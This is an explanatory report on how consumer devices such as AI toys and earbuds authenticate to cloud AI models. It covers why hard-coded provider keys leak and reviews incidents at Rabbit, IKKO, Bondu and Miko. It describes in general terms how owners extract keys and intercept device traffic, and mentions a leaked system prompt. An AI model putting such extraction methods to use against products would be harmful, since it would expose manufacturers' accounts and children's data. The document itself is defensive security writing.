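# Authentication and access control for cloud AI services in consumer devices

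## How does a consumer device reach a cloud AI model, and what does an API key do?

Many talking toys, earbuds, wearables and household gadgets contain no large AI model of their own. They record speech or pictures, send them over the internet to a model in a company's data centre, and play or display what comes back. Running the model costs money, so the company serves only requests that carry proof that they are authorised. Authentication and access control are the techniques for supplying and checking that proof. For most AI services, the proof is an API key, a long-lived string of characters that the company issues to a customer's account. The company serves requests that carry the key and bills the account for them. (API stands for application programming interface, the set of requests that one program can make of another.) This arrangement is awkward for consumer devices because the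 customer is the device's manufacturer, but the device is in someone else's home.

### From the microphone to the answer

Toys are a convenient example because the chain from device to model is short and at least one maker, the Silicon Valley company Curio, has published an account of how its plush toys work. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) defines AI toys as physical products with voice-based chatbots that connect to the internet, and includes Curio's Grem among the toys tested.

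Suppose a child wants to ask Grem why the sky is blue. Shaking the toy or pressing its power button puts it into listening mode, and a box inside with a microphone and a speaker records the question. When the child stops talking, the box encrypts the recording and sends it over the home Wi-Fi to Curio's servers. Software there works out what the child said, and a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate language) produces a reply. The servers send the reply back over the Wi-Fi, and the toy speaks it in a synthetic voice. Curio compares its model to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but doesn't name a supplier, so it is unclear whether an outside company runs the model.

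The parent's phone is used to set up and manage the toy. Curio's companion app pairs with the toy over Bluetooth, which the toy needs only at certain moments, such as enrolling or joining a new Wi-Fi network. Parents also use the app to install updates, add a prompt (asking for more talk about dinosaurs, say), and read or delete transcripts, which Curio erases after 90 days even if parents don't. The question about the sky never passes through the phone. Other products, especially earbuds, may depend on the phone for their internet connection, and then the app's code matters as much as the device's.

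There are five parties to distinguish: the owner, the device, the companion app, the manufacturer's server and the provider. The manufacturer sells the device and holds an account with the provider. The provider, a company such as OpenAI or Google, runs the model and bills for its use. The owner usually has no contract with the provider. In an article on a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, Futurism describes toymakers as developers who pay AI companies for access to models. It says the group found that the AI companies do little to police what those developers build.

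*AI Teddy Bears*, a forum post, describes a toy called Witpaw that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model but had no AI hardware on board. The buyer paid $70, with no subscription, and could only guess how the manufacturer covered the cost of using the model. Somebody pays for every exchange with a toy like that, so the provider needs a way to identify whom to charge.

### Authentication, authorization and metering

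A provider has to determine who is calling (authentication), what that caller may do (authorization) and whose account to charge (metering). A well-planned system can use a different mechanism for each, but an API key often does all three. *Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI credentials in iPhone apps, describes provider-issued credentials as both authenticating requests and authorizing billable use.

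OpenAI's API keys are used for authentication, authorization, and metering. *Best practices for API key safety* describes a key as a unique code that identifies a customer's requests, which is authentication of a sort, and adds that customers can assign permissions to individual keys, which is authorization. For metering, the *API Overview* explains that usage counts against a particular organization and a project within it.

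According to Google's instructions for the Gemini API, standard API keys tie a request to a project for billing and quota purposes but "don't identify a caller", which limits how finely anyone can set permissions. Google has been replacing these keys with what it calls authorization keys. Each authorization key belongs to a service account, an identity that Google Cloud gives to a piece of software instead of a person, and the Gemini API handles the request under that account's identity and permissions. Google set September 2026 as the date from which the Gemini API would reject standard keys.

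Neither sort of key identifies an individual toy. If a manufacturer ships 50,000 talking bears that all carry the same provider key (the manufacturer's own API key for the AI service), the provider sees one customer making many requests. The key doesn't distinguish one bear from another, or a bear from a laptop using a copy of the key, and all the charges go on one bill. The provider also can't revoke the key to cut off one misbehaving bear without cutting off all the others. OpenAI's *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* warns that sharing a key among colleagues likewise makes usage harder to track.

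### Bearer credentials and proof of possession

An API key is a bearer credential, meaning that, like cash, it works for whoever presents it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, provides the standard definition. Any party that holds a bearer token can use it in every way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key.

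Gao and colleagues add that providers' keys stay valid until somebody revokes them. This is true by default, but OpenAI now lets customers give a project key an expiry date and recommends doing so. An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen key but doesn't prevent its use before then.

A device can authenticate by sending the server a secret string, such as an API key, which the server checks against its list. Anyone who has seen the string can send it too. The alternative is proof of possession, in which the device holds a private key that it never sends. The server holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. The server sends a random number, the device signs it and returns the signature, and the server checks the signature. Someone who copies that signature cannot reuse it, because the server will send a different number next time.

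Fett, Campbell and colleagues specify a version of this for ordinary web requests in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The server that issues an access token binds it to the client's public key. For every request, the client signs a new statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a cryptographic fingerprint of the token. The server can also require the statement to include an unpredictable number it chooses, much like the bear's random challenge. The server refuses the request if the signature fails or the details do not match, so a stolen token is useless by itself.

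Proof of possession shows that the sender can use the right private key, but not that the device is free from tampering. This limit matters a good deal for toys. Fett and colleagues point out that hostile code running inside the client can sign requests with the key without copying it, and they treat that attack as out of scope. The protection fails altogether if an attacker can copy the key from the device's storage.

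### Where the provider key sits

The simplest way to connect a device is to have it call the provider directly with the provider key. The manufacturer writes the key into the companion app or the firmware, the software stored in the device that runs its hardware, so every unit sold comes with a copy. Each request to the provider includes the key. The manufacturer does not have to build or pay for a server. Because conversations pass directly between the home and the provider, the manufacturer sees only usage figures and whatever the provider stores in the manufacturer's account.

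This design can also leak the manufacturer's instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, because the device has to send them along with the user's words. Gao and colleagues found 54 iPhone apps that sent provider keys directly, and 28 of them exposed their system prompts in the same requests. OpenAI and Google both tell developers to send requests through a server the developers run instead, and Google explains that users can extract keys from code that runs on their own devices.

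In the relay design, the device sends the question to a manufacturer's server, the relay, which checks the request, attaches the provider key and forwards it to the provider. The key stays on the relay, and the device never contacts the provider directly. Both companies handle the conversation, but the provider doesn't have to learn which household it came from. Curio says audio goes first to its own servers, which fits this design, though its account is incomplete. The relay also lets the manufacturer keep transcripts for parents or filter replies before a child hears them.

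A device that reaches the model through a relay still needs a credential to show the relay that it is authorized. Gao and colleagues found apps whose relays required no credential, so anyone who knew the relay's address and request format could use the model at the developer's expense without ever seeing the provider key.

With short-lived tokens, the device connects directly to the provider, while the provider key stays on the manufacturer's server. OpenAI's *Connect a browser to GPT-Live* describes the exchange for web browsers and mobile apps, and a toy could follow the same pattern. The client asks the developer's server for a temporary key. The server uses its standard key to get one from OpenAI and passes it to the client, which uses it to open a voice session with OpenAI. The temporary key is a bearer credential that soon expires. The manufacturer does not receive the spoken conversation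 unless the device or the provider sends it a copy.

OpenAI has partly addressed the anonymity of the 50,000 bears. When the server requests the temporary key, it can attach a scrambled identifier for the individual user, which OpenAI binds to the key. OpenAI can then tell one user's sessions from another's without learning a name. OpenAI also documents a variant without a temporary key, in which the developer's server uses the standard key to set up each session for the client, and the audio then travels directly between the client and OpenAI.

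### The person who owns the device

A threat model describes the attackers a system must withstand and what they can do. For a consumer device, it has to begin with the owner, because anyone can buy one, even if most owners of a talking bear only want to talk to it. Someone who buys a single unit, new or second-hand, can open the case, read the memory chips, run the companion app on any phone they choose and connect the toy to a network they control. At Witpaw's price, this access costs $70. If every unit carries the same secret, the manufacturer is relying on every present and future customer not to misuse it.

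Encryption in transit does not change this, although manufacturers often cite it when security comes up. Most internet traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. When a toy connects, the server presents a certificate that confirms its name. The toy and the server then agree on new secret keys, which they use to encrypt what they send and detect any alteration on the way. Usually only the server proves its identity, so the toy still needs a credential of its own.

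The IETF's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026) is the current text of the protocol. The protocol's primary goal is to provide a secure channel between two peers, and according to the RFC, its protections should hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network. A neighbour on the same Wi-Fi, the operator of a hotel hotspot or an employee of the internet company can see that a toy is talking to some server, but cannot read the question, the answer or the API key.

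The promise covers the channel, however, and the toy is one end of it. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) describes the threat model behind the internet's protocols. Under this model, the attacker has nearly complete control of the communications channel, but the end-systems "have not themselves been compromised" (quoted in IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*). The 2003 document describes defending a protocol after one end is compromised as "extraordinarily difficult", though designers can limit the damage.

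That assumption does not hold against an owner who can open the device. The device must have the key in readable form before it can encrypt it for sending, and whoever controls the device also controls which servers it trusts. Gao and colleagues used this control when they ran their 444 apps on iPhones they had configured themselves, and they could read the TLS-protected traffic of most of the apps without breaking any encryption. Their results cover phone apps, not toys, but the reasoning applies to any device whose owner can change which servers it trusts.

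### Why an AI service raises the stakes

Consumer products used keys for online services long before they included chatbots. A weather station fetches forecasts and a shop's website displays a map, often with a key that anyone can find, and for years this did little harm. According to Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Google told developers for more than a decade that such keys were not secrets and could go in the code of a public web page. The keys identified a project for billing.

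Google then launched Gemini on the same key system. If a developer switched on the Gemini API in a project, a map key already in that project could start working for Gemini too, without warning. Leon, writing for the security company Truffle Security, searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys that worked for Gemini. One had been on a Google product's website since at least February 2023. Google at first judged the behaviour to be intended, but later reclassified the report as a bug. In June 2026 the Gemini API began rejecting keys that had no restrictions on their use.

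This case is useful because the keys and where they were stored stayed the same, and only the service they gave access to changed. Part of the difference is cost. Map services can also charge for use, but AI charges can be much larger. OpenAI bills voice sessions by their duration, and Leon estimated that an attacker making full use of Gemini could run up thousands of dollars a day on one account. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a key's theft. A stolen key to an AI model is also useful to more people, and for more purposes, than one to a weather service.

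The harm from an exposed key also depends on what the account contains. A key for a map service gives access to maps, which are already public. Leon found that a key with access to Gemini could also reach files and cached material that the project's owner had stored through the service, and OpenAI warns that an exposed key may compromise some account data. The risk to a child's conversations depends on where the manufacturer keeps them. Curio stores transcripts on its own servers, which a provider key would not normally give access to. If a manufacturer leaves recordings or chat histories in its account with the provider, they are protected by the same key that it uses for billed requests.

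## Why can a key shipped inside a device not be kept secret?

A provider key in firmware or app code is a hard-coded credential, a secret that is usually the same in every copy of a product. The flaw is listed as *CWE-798* in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community list of recurring software and hardware flaws maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. In the inbound variant, a product checks callers against a built-in password, such as a factory login shared by every router of the same model. In the outbound variant, a product uses a built-in credential to get into another system, as a toy does with a provider key. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high and calls extracting a password from a compiled program "usually very simple".

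A manufacturer might hope to do better than usual. The case against relying on that hope is short:

To use a bearer key, a device must send the key itself, so it must at some point have the key in readable form.

Premise 2: Whoever controls a device can observe what it stores and sends.

Premise 3: Every unit carries the same key.

Conclusion: One determined buyer can expose the key for the whole fleet.

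Eran Hammer-Lahav wrote in a 2008 blog post that distributing a secret with every copy of an application compromises it (quoted in *client secret used in Native App profile*, a message on an IETF mailing list). Denniss and Bradley (2017) made this formal guidance in *OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps*. Developers should not treat a secret in an app with many users as confidential, "as one user may inspect their copy and learn the shared secret". A login server that still asks for such a secret must not accept it as proof of which app is calling.

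### How well the premises hold up

A manufacturer could leave a bearer key out of the firmware and have the toy download it at start-up, which makes the key easier to replace. But the toy must still have the key in memory when it makes a request, and an owner who can copy the credentials the toy used to download the key can download it too. The only way to keep the key secret is never to give it to the device.

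The second premise needs evidence, because "can observe" might mean a free download or months in a laboratory. A key in use tends to be in several places. It may be in the program itself or in a settings file beside it. If the companion app calls the provider, the app contains another copy, and people can often download the app without buying the toy. While the software runs, the key is in working memory, and every request sends it over the network. Alecci, Samhi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps*, searched only the first two places, giving a language model each app's file of text constants and the strings in its code, and found credentials in both.

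Some owners inspect what their devices send. Goldman (2026), in *Reverse Engineering My Coway Air Purifier to Ditch the Cloud*, investigated a household air purifier to run it without the maker's servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev hacks Coway air purifier to cut it off from the cloud*, the purifier downloaded a certificate over an unencrypted connection, which let a home server stand in for Coway's.

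An attacker doesn't have to own the device. A collective called stegan0gram took Flock equipment from the field, including a licence-plate camera that was in use, and copied the camera's storage. Lee examined the published copy and found numerous flaws, including login secrets built into the software, as described in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials* (2026).

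Neither case involved an AI key, and both took skill. A manufacturer can also make extracting a key harder by disabling the test connections on the circuit board or encrypting the memory chip. These measures would probably stop most owners, but they would have to stop all of them to keep the key secret.

The third premise is the easiest to change because it is a design choice. Denniss and Bradley make an exception for secrets that a server issues separately to each installed copy, since someone who takes apart their own copy then learns only their own credential. A manufacturer could in theory put a different provider key in each bear, which would at least let it cut off a single bear. However, anyone who extracted a key could still do whatever its permissions allowed, and the provider would still bill the manufacturer. The providers' tools also don't seem designed for this. Google's AI Studio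 displays at most 100 keys, and the manufacturer in the earlier example has 50,000 bears.

If all three premises hold, one buyer who extracts the key is enough to expose it, even if most owners are harmless. If one owner in 10,000 is able and willing to extract the key, and owners act independently, the chance that none of 50,000 owners does so is (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.7%. The one in 10,000 is an invented figure, but the number of units sold is the exponent, so the chance that the key stays secret falls as more toys are sold. Once someone posts the key online, others can use it without knowing how to extract it. Keys have been exposed in products on sale, including the Rabbit r1 handheld assistant and IKKO's AI earbuds.

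### Hiding the key better

The weakest way for a manufacturer to disguise a key is to encode it, which means rewriting it in another alphabet by a public rule that anyone can reverse. Encoding can hide a key from search tools that look for its usual format, but it offers little other protection. Alecci and colleagues found and decoded eight Google keys that developers had encoded this way and that older tools had missed.

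Obfuscation makes a key harder to extract. The developer splits or scrambles the key, and the program reassembles it when needed. But the program must contain the instructions for reassembling it, so a patient attacker can follow them, or let the program reassemble the key and then read it from memory.

Encrypting the key gives the manufacturer a second secret to hide, because a toy has to decrypt the key with nobody there to type a password, so the decryption key must also be somewhere in the toy. MITRE lists hard-coded cryptographic keys as a variant of the same weakness. It also advises developers to keep outbound credentials outside the code, in a strongly protected, encrypted file that no outsider can reach. This is sensible for a server in a locked room, but anyone who buys the toy has physical access to the device and the file stored on it.

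A device normally accepts any certificate issued for the right server name by an authority the device trusts. An owner who can add an authority to the trusted list can read the traffic, as Gao and colleagues did with most of the iPhone apps they studied. Certificate pinning blocks this simplest form of interception by making the app or device accept only a particular certificate or public key that the developer chose in advance. It also protects owners from other people's false certificates. But the check runs in software on the owner's device. An owner who can alter that software can remove the check, and one who can read the device's memory can find the key there without intercepting any traffic.

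These measures have some value. Suppose a good disguise stops nine in ten of the owners who would otherwise have succeeded, so that only one owner in 100,000 still does. The chance that the key stays secret through 50,000 sales rises from 0.7% to about 61%. That could help a small company that needs a few months to build something better. By 500,000 sales, the chance falls back to 0.7%.

Finding these keys is also getting easier. Alecci and colleagues built a tool that searches an app in about 43 seconds for less than a cent, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They manually checked a sample of 94 finds that earlier tools had missed, and 76 were real secrets. They point out that attackers could run the same kind of search.

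### Why a secure chip does not help

A secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that stores keys, works well for proof of possession because it can sign the server's challenge without releasing the private key.

A provider that uses bearer keys requires the key itself in each request, so a signature from the chip is not enough. The chip must therefore release the key to the main processor, which builds the request. From then on, the key is as exposed as one read from an ordinary settings file. The chip still protects the key while the toy is switched off, but anyone who has the toy can switch it on.

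A possible exception is a device with a protected area that can build and encrypt the entire request, so the readable key never has to leave it. But every unit would still share the same key, and a successful attack on one chip would expose it. A manufacturer with such hardware could instead give each device its own private key.

### How keys get into products

Manufacturers still put keys in devices, even though the objection to doing so has been in print since 2008. They do this partly because the method works well when building only one device.

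Espressif makes inexpensive Wi-Fi chips for small gadgets. Its ready-made OpenAI component has the developer pass an OpenAI key to a function that runs on the chip, and the company's walkthrough does the same. In Soldered Electronics' *OpenAI Text Prompt*, an example for a small electronic-paper display, the board sends the key with each request. This is reasonable for a hobbyist with one board and their own key. The third premise is false in that case, because no other unit carries the key and the person who can read it already owns it. If a company builds a prototype from the same example, puts its own key in and copies the result into 50,000 toys, the premise becomes true even though the code is otherwise the same.

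Shared projects can spread the habit of hard-coding keys. In the OpenAI forum thread *Solving ESP32 voice assistant API errors*, someone answering a user's question noticed that a public voice-assistant project contained an organization's hard-coded key. The project also contacted a second, unfamiliar service, and the responder warned that the user had probably sent that service their own key by typing it into the same field. OpenAI publishes a safer example for the same family of chips, called ElatoAI, which uses a relay.

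Contract manufacturing can make a key harder to notice. The brand may have bought the firmware along with the hardware, and may not have the source code to check. If the supplier sells one design to several brands, the same key could be in all of their devices.

Even when nobody means a device to have a key, the build system can put one in. The build system, the set of machines that turns source code into a finished product, needs its own credentials, for instance to fetch code from private repositories. Developers commonly supply these as environment variables, which are named settings that programs on the machine can read. Google recommends this method for Gemini keys because it keeps them out of the source code, but the keys still end up in the product if the build copies the variables into it.

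hhh.hn's *My security camera shipped a GitHub admin token in its login page* (2026) describes how a researcher found the token in firmware that anyone could download from the website of Hanwha Vision, a South Korean maker of security cameras. One setting in the camera's web interface should have received one or two values from the build machine, but it received the machine's entire environment, including the token. The token appeared in about 30 files and gave administrator rights over hundreds of the company's repositories on GitHub, a service that stores source code. It had nothing to do with an AI model, but an AI provider's key in the same environment would have been exposed in the same way.

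The researcher suspected that the camera might send the token to anyone who opened its administration page, but had no camera to test this on. A search of about 500 other firmware files, 62% of which could be opened, found three that contained a GitHub token, the same one in each. This looks more like one bad build configuration than a company-wide practice. Hanwha revoked the token within 12 hours of receiving the report.

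Hanwha had encrypted the firmware, but this gave little protection because the program that installs updates contained the decryption key in disguised form. A year earlier, Hanwha Vision's *Firmware decryption key disclosure* (2025) had responded to published research on a similar problem in some of the company's older cameras and reported no known breaches. In 2026 the researcher handed much of the analysis to an AI coding agent and left it to work unattended, so a manufacturer that relies on obscurity can no longer assume the work is too tedious for anyone to attempt.

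Hanwha Vision's *Cybersecurity Enhancement of Wisenet 9 Products* (2025) has a chapter on secure elements for its newer cameras. Such a chip would not have protected this token, because nobody had decided to store it in a camera.

### When an exposed key may be acceptable

Not every key is worth protecting. If a key does very little, a manufacturer can reasonably let people find it and spend its money elsewhere. Google tells customers of Firebase, its platform for app developers, that Firebase keys are "OK to include in code or checked-in config files". These keys identify a project, and separate controls govern access. Security Rules determine which users can reach which data, and App Check determines which apps can call the service.

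The reply holds if a leaked key does little harm and can't do more later. Firebase's conditions are roughly meant to ensure this. The key must work only for Firebase services, the developer must set up the other controls, and an app with password logins may need a lower limit on login requests so that a stranger with the key can't guess passwords quickly. MITRE also suggests limiting a built-in credential to the actions the product needs, though it doesn't consider this a complete solution.

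A manufacturer that decides a key is harmless has to be sure it will stay harmless for as long as the toys are in use. The map keys that Leon found on public web pages posed little risk when their owners published them, but a much greater one once Gemini started accepting them.

A key that gives access to a paid AI model is seldom safe to ship inside a device. Firebase tells developers never to allow the Gemini Developer API on a publicly accessible key. Google lets customers restrict a key to particular internet addresses, but this helps little when toys are spread across thousands of home networks. A low spending limit would limit the bill, if the provider enforces it, but a thief who used up the allowance would also stop every toy that shared it from talking.

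Firebase AI Logic, which lets apps call Gemini without going through a developer's own server, comes closest to making the idea work for AI because it no longer relies on the key to grant access. *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (Firerun, 2026) reported that Firebase would begin rejecting requests without a valid App Check token on 2 November, though developers could postpone the change until 21 January 2027. To get a token, an app must pass a check by a service such as Apple's App Attest or Google's Play Integrity. The services Firerun lists cover Apple, Android and web apps. They may suit a companion app, but they don't cover a plush toy that connects to the internet through its own chip.

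## What happened in products sold with exposed keys or open back ends?

IKKO's ActiveBuds earbuds were sold with an OpenAI key inside them, which is close to the textbook case of an exposed key. The failures of the Rabbit r1 handheld assistant and the Bondu talking toy seem to have been outside the device itself. Rabbit's keys were in the company's own code. Bondu left its back end (the servers and databases behind the product) open to strangers, though no one has reported that it lost a key.

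### Rabbit r1

In late April 2024, the start-up Rabbit released the r1, a small $199 device meant to order food, look up the weather and answer questions. According to Allan's *Going Down a Rabbit Hole to Jailbreak the R1*, almost all of this work happens on servers. 404 Media's *Researchers Prove Rabbit AI Breach By Sending Email to Us as Admin* calls the r1 essentially an Android app that passes requests to ready-made services, such as ElevenLabs for text-to-speech. After someone installed the r1's app on another device, Rabbit responded that its operating system and AI agent run in the cloud, Digital Trends reported.

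On 25 June 2024 Rabbitude, a group that takes Rabbit's r1 apart to study and modify it, announced that it had got into Rabbit's codebase on 16 May. It had found hard-coded API keys there for ElevenLabs, Microsoft's Azure cloud, Yelp and Google Maps. According to Engadget's *Rabbit R1 security issue allegedly leaves sensitive user data accessible to anybody*, the r1 used Azure to recognise speech, Yelp for reviews and Google Maps to look up places. On 26 June the group disclosed another key, for SendGrid, the service that sent Rabbit's email.

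Rabbitude listed no key for the language model that composed the r1's answers, but the ElevenLabs key could still expose them, because the r1 speaks its answers and ElevenLabs had to receive the text to turn it into speech. Rabbitude said that the keys let anyone read every response any r1 had ever given, alter the responses, replace the voice, or disable every r1 at once. According to Gizmodo's *Hackers Claim They Have Access to a Hoard* (2024), someone with the ElevenLabs key could disable the devices by deleting the voices they relied on. That sounds more like an outage than permanent damage, since Rabbit could presumably have set up new voices. The group also said that the SendGrid key let it see the history of emails sent from Rabbit's domain, including internal spreadsheets.

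The group proved that the SendGrid key worked by emailing several journalists from Rabbit's internal addresses. The evidence for the ElevenLabs claims is less direct. The YouTuber Coffeezilla said in May that Rabbit's source code contained material that would expose every reply, but he was working with Rabbitude at the time, so his statement isn't independent confirmation. Rabbit acknowledged that changing the keys had briefly taken its devices offline, which at least shows how much the r1 depended on the services behind them.

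Reports differ on where the keys were. MalwareTech (2024) wrote that Rabbitude obtained them while reverse engineering the device, and Gizmodo described the SendGrid key as "hardcoded into the Rabbit". If that were right, any buyer with the skill could have found the keys.

Most of the evidence suggests that the keys were in code on Rabbit's servers rather than in the r1 itself. Rabbitude's announcement refers to the codebase. Emily, one of its researchers, criticised Rabbit for leaving keys in code that it ran in containers managed by Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Kubernetes can supply keys to a program when it starts, so Rabbit didn't need to write them into the code. Rabbit later said that an employee had leaked the keys, and didn't mention anyone extracting them from an r1. When Rabbit changed the ElevenLabs key, users said their devices stopped working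 for only a few minutes, which would be surprising if every r1 had needed new firmware first. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because a company's codebase can include the software for its devices, but nobody has shown that taking apart an r1 would have revealed the keys.

If the keys were on the server side, Rabbit had already followed the usual advice to keep them off the device, and they leaked anyway. Eva, another member of Rabbitude, told Gizmodo that hard-coding the keys meant any employee could have reached users' messages. Keeping a key on a server keeps it out of customers' hands, but if the key is in the source code, the manufacturer still has to trust everyone who can read that code.

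Rabbit first said that it had learned of an "alleged data breach" that day and was not aware of any leak of customer data or any compromise of its systems. The researchers responded by sending more emails from Rabbit's addresses. Within hours the company acknowledged that a third party might have had working keys, and said it had replaced them. It then inventoried all its secrets and, according to Android Authority's *Thought the Rabbit R1 saga couldn't get worse?* (2024), found more that it had not stored properly in AWS Secrets Manager, an Amazon service that keeps secrets out of source code.

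In July the company gave a fuller explanation. Rabbit's *penetration test results and security measures to protect data security* says an employee, since dismissed, leaked the keys to a "self-proclaimed 'hacktivist' group". It says the incident "was not caused by a breach of our security systems" and that an outside audit confirmed the company had revoked every secret ever stored in its code. Rabbit also said its logs showed no abuse of the keys beyond the emails, and that it had already been moving secrets out of the code, starting with those that gave access to personal information.

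404 Media's *Rabbit Says Breach 'Not Caused by a Breach'* rejects this description because insider leaks are a common way for outsiders to get into a company. That seems right, since a security system that works only if no employee ever leaks the code is a weak defence. Emily called the question of who leaked the code a "misdirect". Emily also agreed that Rabbitude had stolen no customer data, but said the group could have done so if it had been malicious.

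Rabbit and Rabbitude also disagree about when the company learned that the group held the ElevenLabs key. Rabbitude said Rabbit had known for a month and had done nothing about it, while Rabbit said it found out on 25 June. The group's own dates don't quite match either. Eva later claimed access for "over two months", but 16 May to 25 June is under six weeks. The group may have got in earlier or kept some access for longer.

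Rabbit offered a penetration test (an attempted break-in by hired experts) as evidence that its defences were working. 404 Media says the test followed the June incident, but Gizmodo's *Rabbit Says Former Employee Handed Hacking Collective the Keys* says the firm Obscurity Labs did it between 29 April and 10 May, before the date Rabbitude gives for its break-in. If Gizmodo's dates are correct, the test can't show whether Rabbit's repairs worked. The test also left out the outside service that stored users' login sessions, because Rabbit couldn't authorise an attack on another company's system.

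Rabbit disclosed a separate problem that July. The r1 had been saving its responses on the device and keeping them after the user logged out, so a later owner might have been able to recover them. Rabbit reduced what the device stored and added a factory reset.

### IKKO ActiveBuds

iKKO's ActiveBuds are wireless earbuds whose charging case has a touchscreen and runs Android. The company's *ActiveBuds AB02* page lists them at $329 and advertises a voice assistant using ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, along with two-way interpretation in 62 languages, "all free of charge".

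A researcher who publishes on the MGD Productions blog examined a version of IKKO's Activebuds earbuds whose case called OpenAI directly with IKKO's own key. The findings reached a wide audience in July 2025 through ajdude's Hacker News thread, *Exploiting the IKKO Activebuds “AI powered” earbuds*. The thread's headline dates the original post to 2024, so IKKO may have fixed the problem well before most people heard about it.

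IKKO had also left on the debugging connection that Android developers use to install and inspect apps. According to commenters who had read the post, the app encrypted its stored secrets and kept part of the decryption code in a heavily obscured library. The researcher obtained the key despite these protections.

Anyone with the key could have used OpenAI's models at IKKO's expense, though nobody in the thread reported that this had happened. The model's instructions also seem to have leaked. A commenter quoted a passage that forbade the model to discuss Chinese politics, for "severely life threatening reasons" that it was not supposed to reveal. This wording was presumably meant to make the model follow the rule.

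ajdude, in *Investigating Security Concerns with IKKO Activebuds Running Android*, quotes the researcher as saying that, "unlike with rabbit", this issue had been "properly reported and patched". Commenters described the repair as a new key and a relay that checks the device's IMEI, the number that identifies a phone or similar device to a mobile network. They also said that IKKO had offered to sponsor the researcher's YouTube channel, which had no videos on it. Some took this for a clumsy attempt to buy silence. Others thought that the developers might simply have been trying to reward the researcher out of the marketing budget. All of this comes from the researcher and the researcher's readers, and not from IKKO.

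The relay was an improvement because an owner who takes the earbuds apart no longer finds a key that works with OpenAI. The IMEI check is harder to judge. An IMEI is an identifier, like a serial number, and manufacturers often print it on the box. If the relay accepts any request that includes a valid IMEI, the number works as a bearer credential that isn't very secret. IKKO can at least block one device without blocking the rest. The commenters don't say whether the relay checks anything else or limits how much each device can use.

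Commenters in the thread disagreed over whether the change helped customers. One, rvnx, argued that the original design was better for privacy because conversations went straight to OpenAI and only one of the assistant's modes sent IKKO a copy. With a relay, every message passes through IKKO. In rvnx's view, the company bore the risk of a stolen key, and customers were better off keeping it that way. Another commenter replied that shipping an OpenAI key on a device is not feasible, since anyone could run up charges on it.

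The reply is right about the key but doesn't address the point about privacy. IKKO doesn't have to store the conversations that pass through its relay, but many manufacturers will want to, for instance to give the model what a customer said last week.

### Bondu

Bondu markets its talking toy for children aged three to nine. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, security researcher Thacker (2026) describes how a neighbour who had pre-ordered two asked whether they were safe. Thacker was at first fairly reassured because the toy was expensive and Bondu's website had a section on safety and mentioned two certifications.

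Parents managed Bondu's toy through a phone app. As far as Thacker could tell, Bondu's servers put together the prompt using the child's profile and earlier conversations, and the product ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. Thacker reports no exposed key for either model.

About half an hour after starting to look, Thacker's friend Joel found a web page with a button for logging in with Google. He assumed it was a portal for parents, but it was the console that Bondu's staff used to run the whole service, and it let in anyone with a Google account. Google's login confirmed that a visitor controlled a particular account (authentication), but the console didn't check whether that account belonged to someone who worked at Bondu (authorization).

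The console contained transcripts of every conversation children had had with the toy. It also listed children's names and birth dates, family members' names, each child's likes and dislikes, and the goals parents had set. A stranger could have learned enough about a child to pose as a family friend. For each toy, the console showed the battery level, whether the toy was awake, and a location derived from its IP address.

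The researchers found another flaw in the interface that supplied data to Bondu's software. They could retrieve a child's profile by guessing the child's ID number. This flaw, called an insecure direct object reference, occurs when a server returns a requested record without checking that the caller is allowed to see it. Locking the console would not have fixed this, because the requests didn't go through it.

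The console could also reboot toys and update their firmware. Thacker doesn't say whether a visitor could have installed their own firmware or only triggered an official update. Some of Bondu's design choices limited the harm. Its servers deleted audio recordings after a set period, and the console had no way to listen through a toy's microphone or change what the toy said during a live session.

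Bondu reacted quickly once the warning reached the right person. Joel wrote to the support address at 4:43 on a Saturday afternoon, contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later, and sent the full report at 6:44. The console was offline by 6:54. Bondu fixed the reported flaws by the next day, found a few more of the same kind, and began setting up a programme to reward people who report others. (Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, which must be a slip for 2026, since GPT-5 did not exist in January 2025.)

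The two sides agree on most of the facts. Thacker mentions tens of thousands of sessions, while Hassan (2026), a US senator who wrote to Bondu's chief executive on 3 February, cites more than 50,000 transcripts. Bondu says its access logs showed no unauthorised visitors other than the researchers. That is reassuring if the logs were complete and covered the whole time the console was open, but Thacker doesn't say how long that was. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026) reports that Hassan asked the company to explain how the exposure happened.

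Axios also says that Bondu relaunched the portal "with authentication measures", although the old console already required a login. The problem was that it admitted everyone who logged in, which a stronger password or a second login step would not have changed. Bondu needed a list of who was allowed in, and ideally a rule about which records each person could open.

Such a list does not solve another problem Thacker raises, which is that everyone at Bondu shared the work of customer support and so had access to the children's data. Criminals often trick or bribe support staff, as they have done at phone companies to take over customers' numbers. Eva had made much the same complaint about Rabbit, where too many employees could also reach what customers had said.

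### Miko

In February 2026, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote to a second toy company, Miko, which sells an AI-powered toy robot. *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, says that Miko had left a dataset open to anyone. The dataset reportedly contained thousands of the toys' replies to children, often with names and details of the conversation. Miko took it down after receiving the letter.

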